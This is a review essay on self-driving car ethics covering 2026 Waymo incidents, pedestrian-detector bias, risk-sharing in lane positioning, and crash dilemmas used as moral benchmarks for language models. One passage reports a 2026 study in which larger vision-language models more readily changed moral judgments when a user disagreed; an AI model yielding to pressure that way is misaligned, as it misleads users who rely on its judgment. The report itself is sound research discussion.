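Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned routine driving. In one, cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the other, NHTSA warned that cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed.

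### A child between parked cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, hidden from the other lane. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. Waymo reported the collision the same day (NHTSA, 2026).

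Of all these incidents, this one looks most like the start of a crash dilemma. But whether such a crash is unavoidable depends on how fast the car was going before anyone appeared. A car travelling at speed v, with response time ρ and braking rate b, needs a distance of

vρ + v²/2b

to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, it needs about 7.4 metres. If a child might step out 4 metres ahead, it would have to pass the queue at no more than 11 mph.

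Engineers in the industry had considered the case of a child emerging from behind a parked car. Martinho and colleagues quote a document from Mobileye, then owned by Intel, on choosing a speed at which the car wouldn't hit the child. In another report, Intel promised that its system would always brake in time unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". To keep that promise literally, a car would have to crawl past every parked van. Somebody therefore has to decide how much delay to accept for the extra safety, and ethicists who begin with the child already in the road don't address that decision.

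### Pedestrians that detectors miss

A car cannot protect people it fails to detect, and detection software works less well for some people than for others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) sorted pedestrians in a large collection of driving images by skin tone. Standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor partly hidden pedestrians explained the gap.

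Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images. Accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children. It differed by 7.52% between people with light and dark skin, and by only 1.1% between men and women. A revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasises age most, so the finding about children seems firmer.

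These researchers tested detectors on photographs. A commercial car may also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it gets many chances to detect someone as it approaches. The gaps they found are therefore not a direct measure of deaths, and no investigator has linked them to the collision in Santa Monica.

The results contrast oddly with the preferences of Moral Machine users, who strongly favoured sparing the young. If children are harder to detect, a car could put them at greater risk without anyone having chosen that. Germany's rule against weighing lives by age would not prevent this, because the added risk would come from detection errors rather than from valuing children less.

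In crash dilemmas the car recognises everybody, so they could not have exposed the problem of cars failing to recognise some people. Computer scientists who study fairness did investigate it. The companies' reports contained nothing on fairness, which suggests that the people building the cars gave the problem much less attention.

### Who gets the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. Video showed that the operator had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. The agency's job is to find causes, not to assign fault, but it placed the operator's failure at a nearly impossible task ahead of the failures of the company that gave her that task.

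The NTSB also thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the finding is not unfair to her. But Uber had given one person the task of watching a machine that usually worked, and had no effective way of checking whether she was watching.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a similar case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

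School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blamed the worker in its headline. But the NTSB had not determined a cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The worker was wrong, but Waymo had designed a system in which one mistake by a worker in another state could override the car's correct decision. Companies disagree about whether to allow such overrides. In the reports that Martinho and colleagues read, Mercedes-Benz and Intel gave the car the final decision, whereas AutoX let remote staff overrule it.

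Crash dilemmas leave out such workers. Outside machine ethics, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human with little real control may absorb the blame when an automated system fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about companies' use of remote workers.

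### Jobs and street design

The future of employment ranked low among the issues in the company reports, and crash dilemmas do not address it. Labour researchers had nonetheless studied it. In *Driverless?*, the sociologist Steve Viscelli (2018) estimated that self-driving lorries could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers in the United States. The incidents raise a different question about jobs: what happens to the people who still do the work? Uber's operator sat alone in the car at night, Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and Waymo's worker had to judge a Texas street from Michigan. How safe self-driving cars will be depends partly on how well such people are trained and how many cars each of them has to look after.

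Street design is an old subject in transport research. According to Martinho and colleagues, transport ethics before self-driving cars was mainly about matters such as fair pricing and the costs and benefits of new projects. A planner would notice that the road in Tempe had a 45 mph limit and that the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet from a spot where, Streetsblog USA reported, people already habitually crossed. In Santa Monica, the car hit the girl about 40 feet past the point where the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph.

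Safety investigators can pass over such things too. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as a factor in her death, but did not mention the speed limit or the distance to the crosswalk.

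## Whether answers to crash dilemmas carry over to ordinary driving

Keeling thinks verdicts about crash dilemmas can help decide how a car should drive in ordinary conditions. Roff doubts it, and Basl and Behrends deny that a verdict about one kind of situation can settle how to build a car that will face every kind. One way to judge between them is to identify the questions that ordinary driving raises and ask whether a dilemma could have answered them.

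### From machine ethics to risk management

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall made an early attempt to apply machine ethics to cars. He reviewed the Andersons' programs Jeremy and MedEthEx, along with the "Metric of Evil", an army-funded model that adds up the harm a battlefield action would cause. But his own argument started from how long vehicles take to stop. At 100 km/h, a car needs three seconds and a loaded lorry eight, and nobody can predict for that long what everyone nearby will do. Driving at any useful speed therefore involves some risk, and the car's software or its programmer must decide how much to accept and who bears it.

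One of Goodall's examples is a driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. He argued that this is an ethical decision, though drivers may not think of it as one, because "any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics". He complained that most research on morality dealt with "single choices with known outcomes", four years before Roff made a similar objection. He also warned that society might not accept a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died.

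In the chapter, Goodall still called ethical decisions especially important when a car cannot avoid crashing, and he used the case of the motorcyclist's helmet. He announced a change of direction in the title of a 2016 article, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. Engineers cited the article in *Risk Management Core* (2023), which aims to represent risk explicitly in a car's software.

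In the 2014 chapter, Goodall also borrows an idea from radiation safety. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had observed that radiation rules combine three ethical approaches: someone must justify the exposure, keep the overall harm low, and limit each person's dose. Goodall expected cars to need a similar mixture.

### Crosswalks with a blocked view

Johannes Himmelreich, one of the philosophers Keeling was answering, argued in 2018 that even the most ordinary manoeuvres raise ethical questions. His examples include a left turn across oncoming traffic and a crosswalk that the driver cannot see clearly. A human driver slows down without calculating, but a programmer has to specify by how much, which depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are on that street at that hour.

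Letting the car learn from human drivers would not solve this problem. Himmelreich cites research showing that drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians, so a car that copied them would copy their prejudices. Pedestrians might also exploit a car they know will stop.

Himmelreich also argues that one driver's habits at crosswalks make little difference overall, but software applies the same habits at every crosswalk, which makes them a policy. The policy must balance safety against traffic flow, exhaust emissions and noise. It may also affect street design, since cars that yield reliably could let pedestrians cross anywhere.

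His most striking example comes from American courts, which base damages for a death partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer trying to limit its legal costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. The discrimination would lie in how a car drove before anyone stepped into the road, so the car would never have to choose between a rich pedestrian and a poor one.

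Himmelreich accepts that trolley cases are useful for teaching and for testing moral theories. He claims that people easily overlook the ethics of a crosswalk, which is less obviously a moral problem than a trolley case.

### Passing a cyclist a million times

By 2014, Google was working on how a car should divide risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent from that year for adjusting a car's position within its lane. The car could move away from a lorry for its own safety, even if this took it closer to a small car on the other side. It could also leave more room for vulnerable road users. In related patents, the software multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and compares the totals for different actions.

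An example with invented numbers shows what such software has to decide. A car is passing between a cyclist and a lorry, with 2.5 metres of free space to divide between them. If it hits the cyclist, the cyclist has a 30% chance of dying. If it hits the lorry, the car's only passenger has a 5% chance of dying, and nobody else is in danger. The risk to each person on one pass is

risk = probability of a collision × probability of death in that collision.

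In the middle position, the chance of hitting the cyclist is five in a million, so the cyclist's risk is 0.000005 × 0.3 = 0.0000015. That is negligible for one pass, but it adds up to 1.5 deaths over a million passes:

| Gap to cyclist | Gap to lorry | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist deaths | Passenger deaths | Total deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 m | 1.50 m | 9 | 3 | 2.70 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
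| 1.25 m | 1.25 m | 5 | 5 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 3 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1.75 m | 0.75 m | 2 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The middle position causes the fewest collisions, but leaving the cyclist 1.50 metres of space causes the fewest deaths. A car programmed to protect only its passenger would leave the cyclist one metre, and total deaths would more than double.

In the doctoral thesis *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) argues that ethicists and engineers have each studied half of this problem. Ethicists who study unavoidable crashes assume the collision will happen and consider only how bad it is. Engineers concentrate on preventing collisions, so in this example they would choose the middle position.

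The table also provides the best argument for carrying dilemma answers over to ordinary driving. Moving from 1.25 to 1.50 metres adds 0.2 passenger deaths and prevents 0.6 cyclist deaths, so it saves three cyclists for each additional passenger killed. Moving on to 1.75 metres adds 0.35 passenger deaths and prevents only 0.3 cyclist deaths. Someone who would sacrifice one passenger for three cyclists, but not one for one, should stop at 1.50 metres. Bonnefon and colleagues had this kind of statistical trade-off in mind when they compared driving software to bull bars.

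But asking that question requires knowing the collision rates first, and those have to come from road data or simulation. The table also forces a choice by leaving out the option of waiting behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts explained how a car should behave in such situations. They stressed reducing risk and protecting vulnerable road users, for example by limiting speed where there are pedestrians. According to the study, staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become more dangerous the longer the car hesitates.

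### Software that shares out risk

A motion planner is the part of a car's software that compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. Engineers can include ethical aims in the cost. Suppose a planner considers the total risk, how unequally people share it, and the risk to the person who is worst off. With C for the cyclist's risk and P for the passenger's, it could minimise

cost = w₁(C + P) + w₂|C − P| + w₃ max(C, P).

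The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each aim counts. If only the total counts, the planner leaves the cyclist 1.50 metres. If all three weights are 1, the weighted sum is 1.35 + 0.45 + 0.90 = 2.70 at 1.50 metres and 1.40 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 2.40 at 1.75 metres, so the car moves closer to the lorry. When w₂ and w₃ are equal, the planner switches to 1.75 metres once each exceeds one seventh of w₁.

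Equality alone would be a poor aim. It would favour giving both people a risk of five in a million over giving one of them a risk of one in a million and the other half that, even though the equal risks are worse for both. A limit on each person's risk, like the limit on radiation doses, avoids this problem. If nobody's risk on one pass may exceed one in a million, the planner must rule out the two positions closest to the cyclist.

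Even if each pass is fair to a cyclist, the total risk over a year may not be. Hundreds of cars may overtake someone who cycles to work, and each adds a little to that person's risk. A planner that evaluates one pass at a time cannot account for this accumulated risk, so the people who set its weights have to.

Engineers have begun to develop planners with explicit ethical aims, the subject of Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*. Derek Leben, one of the examiners, had proposed that a car in a crash should give the best chance to whoever is least likely to survive. The formula's term for the worst-off person applies a similar idea to ordinary driving, where the car needs only estimates of risk that it can revise as it drives.

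*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports simulations of a planner that could be set to different perspectives in traffic, including at T-junctions. The egoistic setting left out the risks to others. The collective setting slightly raised the car's own risk and greatly reduced the risk to everyone else. The altruistic setting did worst because it shifted so much of the risk onto the car. The invented table shows the same pattern, since moving from 1.00 to 1.25 metres adds 0.1 passenger deaths and prevents 1.2 cyclist deaths. Simulated results depend on the assumed chances of collision and injury, but they suggest that cars could often protect other people while adding little risk for their passengers.

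### Where 1,807 Germans put the car

Krügel and Uhl tested how people would share out risk in traffic. In December 2021, they showed each participant a picture of a self-driving car between two other vehicles and asked which of 99 positions it should drive in. A collision was least likely in the middle, and red bars under the vehicles showed the chance rising ever more steeply towards either side. The other cars held one to five people, and in some versions a cyclist replaced the car on the right. Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

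On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, the regression estimates were about 11 positions from the middle for an empty self-driving car and about 8 when participants imagined themselves inside, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who imagined themselves inside were accepting a higher chance of dying so that a collision, if it happened, would kill fewer people. They seem to have known this, since 99 of the 108 people in a follow-up study correctly said that the middle was safest for them.

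Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to buy one. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when facing a risk than certain death, just as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if there was a chance of getting out alive.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. In their lane experiment, Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is a question about what is right. They did not ask which car people would buy, and in the 2016 surveys self-interest appeared mainly when people considered what to buy. Krügel and Uhl recommend an experiment in which participants lose real money whenever their car has a collision.

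The sample also excluded more than half of the people who took part. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered two comprehension questions correctly and could continue. Those who solved a well-known arithmetic trick question also put an empty car about three positions further from the fuller vehicle than those who did not. People who failed the comprehension questions might therefore have answered differently.

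The experiment provides only weak evidence about cyclists. With one person on each side, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car passenger, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088). Krügel and Uhl had made the probability of a collision realistic, but they told participants that every collision would kill everyone involved, as in a crash dilemma. This removed the most obvious reason for giving a cyclist more room, which is that cyclists are easier to injure.

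Participants also moved the car less when the fuller vehicle was on the right. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this may reflect a local habit that trolley cases would not include, based on the German rule about forming an emergency lane between the far left lane and the others.

The main result does not seem specific to Germany. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found their preferences very similar. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine, by contrast, sorted countries into three clusters with different priorities. Both results could be right, because people might agree about how to share risk on the road and still disagree about how much age or status should count in a crash.

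### Judging drivers on an ordinary day

Researchers at North Carolina State University wanted to replace crash dilemmas with everyday scenes. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) objected that the Moral Machine felt like a video game and left out the driver's character. They also argued that emergencies result from earlier bad decisions, so software trained only on emergencies would miss warning signs such as a vehicle repeatedly changing lanes without signalling.

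The researchers proposed to study three influences on moral judgment: the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver obeys the rules, and the outcome. They built six scenes in virtual reality, with eight versions of each, and tested them on 125 people. The National Science Foundation supported the work, according to NC State (2023). It had also funded Evans and Lin's project on ethical algorithms, so public money went to both kinds of research.

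For *Morality on the road* (2025), 274 philosophers read short stories about human drivers and rated the driver's actions from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run reaches a yellow light. A caring parent who stopped scored 7.8 on average, and an abusive parent who sped up scored 2.9. A caring parent who sped up scored 4.6, and an abusive parent who stopped scored 4.7. A second story, about taking a cat to the vet, produced no clear pattern.

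*Goodness behind a wheel* used slightly adapted versions of both stories with 457 ethicists, about half of whom watched videos instead of reading. The researchers also showed five scenes, including the original two, to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. The table gives the difference in average rating between the better and the worse version of each factor:

| Participants | Good or bad driver | Obeying or breaking a rule | Good or bad outcome |
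|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethicists, text | +1.06 | −1.37 | +1.97 |
| Ethicists, video | +3.72 | +1.66 | +0.13 |
| Students, surround video (personal view) | +3.27 | +0.88 | +0.73 |

Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rule, while those who watched them preferred drivers who obeyed it. The philosophers in the 2025 study had read much the same text and strongly favoured obedience. The researchers have no compelling explanation for this reversal. A carmaker could hardly base a rule for yellow lights on judgments that change with the medium, so making the scenes more ordinary did not make the answers reliable.

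The driver's character had the most consistent effect but is the hardest factor to apply to a self-driving car, which cannot be a loving or abusive parent. The researchers suggest that people may see aggression or kindness in how a car accelerates, brakes and gives way. Cecchini and Dubljević develop the model for automated driving in *Moral Complexity in Traffic*. *Morality on the road* proposes scoring each of the three factors from 0 to 1 and weighting it, though a programmer would still have to decide which ways of braking count as kind.

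*Morality on the road* also acknowledges that its stories describe what happened rather than what was likely to happen. People tend to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk. A car has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so ratings of stories with known outcomes are a poor guide to how much risk it should take.

The weight that philosophers and ethicists gave to the three factors did not depend on which moral theory they preferred. Trolley cases bring out disagreements between theories well, but these disagreements may matter little at a yellow light. They could matter more when a car has to divide risk between two people, a choice that none of the stories involved.

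### Asking the same people both kinds of question

The most direct test would be to ask the same people how a car should act in a crash dilemma and how it should drive past a cyclist, and see whether one answer predicts the other. None of the work described so far does this. Krügel and Uhl compared Germans in 2021 with Americans surveyed in 2015, and *Goodness behind a wheel* recommends that future research compare high and low stakes directly. *Morality on the road* mentions a 2018 experiment, not about traffic, in which character, rules and outcomes had different effects at low and high stakes. This is a reason to doubt that dilemma answers carry over unchanged.

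Other researchers have added risk to the dilemmas. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people programmed their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices shifted with the perceived risk of injury. In another project in his thesis, Krügel put explicit risks into trolley-like cases and found that both the probability and the severity of a collision mattered to participants. A person's choice between two certain deaths is therefore not enough to predict their choice between two different risks.

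Krügel and Uhl give an example of the same difficulty. A utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but may not have a clear preference between a one-half chance that one person dies and a one-third chance that two people die. This is because the expected number of deaths may not be all that matters about a risk.

### What a dilemma can tell a planner

Dilemmas are most useful for deciding which personal features a car should ignore. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did not want a car to consider social status. That is a good reason to reject software that drives more carefully in rich districts. But somebody first has to notice, without help from a dilemma, that the law on damages encourages such software.

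Dilemmas can also give a rough idea of how much one person's safety should count against another's, and that may be enough to decide where a car should drive. In the invented example, leaving the cyclist 1.50 metres is the best of the four positions if the cyclist's life counts for between one third and seven sixths as much as the passenger's. Two people could disagree considerably within that range and still choose the same position. Someone who thought a cyclist should count double, because cyclists put others in less danger, would want the car to leave 1.75 metres. To tell these views apart, designers would have to ask how strongly people favour one person's safety over the other's.

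Crash dilemmas don't cover some questions about routine conduct, such as how a car should behave after a collision. In the third project of his thesis, Krügel found that people strongly wanted cars to detect collisions and behave properly afterwards, and were willing to pay for the technology. He published that study in 2021, two years before the Cruise crash in San Francisco.

Designers are most likely to go wrong if they treat a preference about certain death as a preference about tiny risks. The 2016 respondents did not want to buy a car that would sacrifice them. A manufacturer might conclude from this that its cars should protect their passengers on every trip. In the example, such a car would pass one metre from the cyclist. Compared with leaving 1.50 metres, this would save 0.3 passengers and kill 1.8 more cyclists per million passes. The 2016 surveys included no question about whether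 buyers would want that trade-off.

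## Crash dilemmas as tests for moral machines and language models

Computer scientists have also used crash dilemmas to test whether a machine is ethical. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) reviewed programs and robots with built-in ethics and found that researchers most often evaluated them with simulated dilemmas. The trolley problem was the most common dilemma.

Dilemmas appealed to engineers as benchmarks, standard tests for comparing systems, because they work for any system, whatever moral theory or programming technique it uses. Nallur wrote that dilemmas offer a "neutral" and "objective" test, and put both words in quotation marks. The alternatives were slow and laborious. One team needed four days to mathematically verify four properties of an unmanned aircraft's planning. Another built a robot that followed Asimov's laws, but a small typing error in how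 it scored outcomes could have reversed its priorities, and only careful experiments would have revealed this. Researchers had tested only three of the ten systems Nallur compared in user studies.

Nallur accepted that the usual dilemmas might reflect the biases of the technologists who chose them, and suggested adding more. His only reply to the objection that dilemmas are the wrong kind of test was that nobody had proposed another objective one. His summary of MedEthEx shows how easily the expected answer can change. He left out the patient's religious reasons for refusing the antibiotic and said the right course was to try again to persuade the patient, whereas the project's ethicists had accepted the refusal.

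### A test without an answer key

The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks such tests rest on a misunderstanding of what dilemmas are for. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix 2022) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a measure of how well a system performs on it. For a program that recognises fruit, the dataset is a set of labelled photographs. If researchers use the Moral Machine as a benchmark, the dataset is the survey's answers, and the measure is how closely the tested system's choices match them.

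Philosophers use thought experiments to expose intuitions, and the conclusions are conditional: if people judge the bystander and footbridge cases differently, a certain principle explains why. Foot wanted to understand abortion and used trams because people have fewer fixed opinions about them. In LaCroix's view, a dilemma has no right answer by design, so a machine cannot get it right. The machine's score measures its agreement with the people surveyed, and LaCroix considers it a "category mistake" to call that score ethical performance.

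LaCroix accepts that dilemmas can prompt intuitions and open new lines of inquiry. Survey answers are a suitable standard for measuring only social acceptability. If philosophers ever established that one theory, such as utilitarianism, was correct, dilemmas could also test whether a machine followed it. He worries that until then a company might call its car ethical because it scored well on trolley cases.

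He goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answers. Foot had no doubt that the tram driver should steer towards the one workman. But the objection to the benchmarks still holds, because a majority in a survey can be wrong. It also applies to tests about everyday life if their answer key comes from a poll.

Researchers still make the mistake he describes. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a very small neural network predicted with 77% accuracy which picture people would click on in Moral Machine scenarios, and concludes that "moral competence does not require large pretrained models".

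### Moral Machine scenarios for chatbots

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made this kind of testing cheap. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the survey's pictures into text and generated 50,000 scenarios. Its prompts instructed the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2", whichever was "better for autonomous driving". The study tested GPT-4 on only 10,000 of the scenarios because of the cost.

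| Model | Clear answers | Strongest preferences |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | More people, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | 95% | Humans over pets, more people, people obeying the law |
| PaLM 2 | Nearly 100% | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 80% | More people, high status, passengers over pedestrians |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to the human averages, though GPT-4's preferences were often stronger. PaLM 2 tended slightly to save the smaller group, and when Takemoto prompted it for a reason, it often generated the explanation that fewer people would die. Takemoto suggested that the closer match might make the ChatGPT models suitable for use in driving, but noted that a strong preference for saving women conflicts with the German ethics commission's rules.

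Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on 460 scenarios in 107 languages, with the two groups in both orders. For each of six contrasts, such as young or elderly, they calculated how often a model spared the first group. They then measured its distance from the human shares:

misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + … + (h₆ − m₆)²]

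Here each h is a human share and each m is the model's share, so the score runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because it gave nearly the same answer every time. Scores also varied by language. The best model scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish, although models did no worse overall in less widely spoken languages.

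This measure can reward odd behaviour. Suppose the public splits 75 to 25 on all six contrasts. A model that always sided with the majority would differ from the public by 0.25 on each and score 0.61, while a model that randomly gave the majority's answer 75% of the time would get a perfect 0. A model that treated men and women equally would score worse because survey users favoured women. Jin and colleagues say that their data describe human answers rather than prescribe how a machine should act, but they also call those answers the "ground truth for alignment".

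### New labels and refusals

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's test of the small Llama 2 model and got virtually the same results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels. For example, if Case 1 spared the young in 60% of the dilemmas about age, a model that always picked Case 1, regardless of its content, would seem to favour the young, with an effect of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When they balanced the scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several attributes. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

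Jin and colleagues used both orders, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem. They also tested five wordings of each prompt on two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five wordings produced the same answer 75.9% of the time, compared with the 37.5% expected if the models had answered at random. The models were therefore responding to the content, but not very consistently.

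Researchers have dealt with models' refusals to answer in at least three ways. Takemoto dropped them from the analysis and left out a larger Llama 2 model because it answered almost none of the questions. Jin and colleagues started the model's answer with words along the lines of "the car should save", so that the model only had to name a group. *CORDA* (2026) counts a refusal as letting the default outcome happen. In its footbridge case, the default is not pushing the large person, so a model that produced unreadable text would count as obeying the rule against direct physical harm.

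Jin and colleagues report that newer models refused much more often than GPT-3, which refused 12.1% of the time. Models readily answered questions about humans and pets or numbers of lives, but avoided questions about gender. People in Bigman and Gray's study responded similarly when they could ask for equal treatment. When Jin and colleagues altered four models to refuse less, the models' answers moved closer to the survey's, which made them better aligned by the study's measure.

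CORDA has a better answer to LaCroix in the prompts that give the model a ranked list of moral rules. These prompts have correct answers because a model can either follow the rules or break them. They test whether the model obeys stated rules, which is useful to know but does not show whether the rules are good.

### Larger models

Takemoto's newer work, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, covers 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It relates a model's distance from the human answers, D, to its size, S:

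D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the survey results, and a model a thousand times larger is about 50% closer. Size explains only half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering are also closer, especially among the smaller models.

A model can match the survey's answers more closely without being steadier in its judgments. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that larger or newer ones were not reliably better at keeping to a moral judgment under pressure. In one family, the larger models changed their judgments more easily when a user disagreed.

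### Quarrels from Reddit

Other researchers have replaced crashes with problems that people bring to chatbots. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The four models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information.

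Altering a trivial detail, such as the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers repeated the same question. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The form of the question mattered most. In a further test, the researchers presented each of 1,200 stories in three formats, asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, or giving no instructions. A model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time.

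Some of this disagreement may come from sorting the free replies into verdicts, since two people who sorted a sample agreed on only 66.1% of it. But even between formats that demanded a fixed verdict, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. So everyday subject matter does not make a model's answers stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva still avoid LaCroix's objection, because they measure consistency and do not claim to know who was in the wrong.

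### Testing moral competence

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise tests that supply a neat scenario with the moral features already picked out and then check only the verdict. They propose to grade five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
- deciding how much each one matters;
- giving moral reasons for them;
- combining them into a coherent judgment;
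- recognising when information is missing.

A crash dilemma tests few of these skills because it presents the relevant facts as all that is known. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise evaluates a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. But graders need a standard for good reasoning. Kilov and colleagues use the judgments of ethicists, who may know more than survey respondents but also disagree with one another.

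Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out a broader plan for testing models in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means doing so for morally relevant reasons. A model's training data may include the trolley problem and commentary on it, so a good answer could be an imitation. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, they want some tests to use unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother, and others to change one detail at a time. For example, a model's judgment of a lie should change if the lie is part of a surprise party, but not if someone tells it on a Monday.

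This method comes from philosophers' work on trolley cases, in which they varied a detail to see whether the judgment changed. Someone still has to decide which details matter, and Haas and colleagues acknowledge that moral standards differ between cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking a model's judgments for structure instead of comparing them with people's. One such check is for transitivity. A model that ranks honesty above loyalty, and loyalty above politeness, should also rank honesty above politeness, though a model with terrible values would pass too if its rankings were consistent.

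### From a test answer to behaviour in use

None of these studies shows that a model's answer to a crash dilemma predicts what it will do for a user. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has established whether models whose answers are closer to the survey results show better moral judgment in practice. Takemoto had justified the original test partly because carmakers might use language models in self-driving cars. But a car's software would have to work from uncertain sensor readings, not from a written description of who will die.

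Indirect evidence suggests that a model's answer in one format is a poor guide to its advice in another, since a new label can reverse a small model's preferences and the form of the question can change a larger model's verdict. Some methods also cannot test models as people now use them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests transitivity, had to switch off reasoning in all five of its models, including GPT-5.2, and leave out Claude, because its method needs the probability of each possible next word. *MoralityGym* (2026) tests behaviour more directly by having software agents act in a simulated world, but most of its 98 scenarios are variations on the trolley problem. AI companies' staged tests of harmful behaviour are more direct still.

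A direct study would give the same models both kinds of task. For example, researchers could check whether models that save executives over homeless people in a dilemma also give homeless users worse advice about housing or medical care. If they did, the dilemma would be an easy way to identify models likely to give such advice, even though nobody would consider its answers correct.

### Inherited framing without car money

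Tests that use Moral Machine scenarios inherit the framing of the debate about cars, with its brake failure, certain deaths and forced choice, even for chatbots that will never control a vehicle. Jin and colleagues mention the criticism that trolley problems are narrow and unrealistic, but use them because the scenarios vary systematically and come with millions of answers from the Moral Machine survey.

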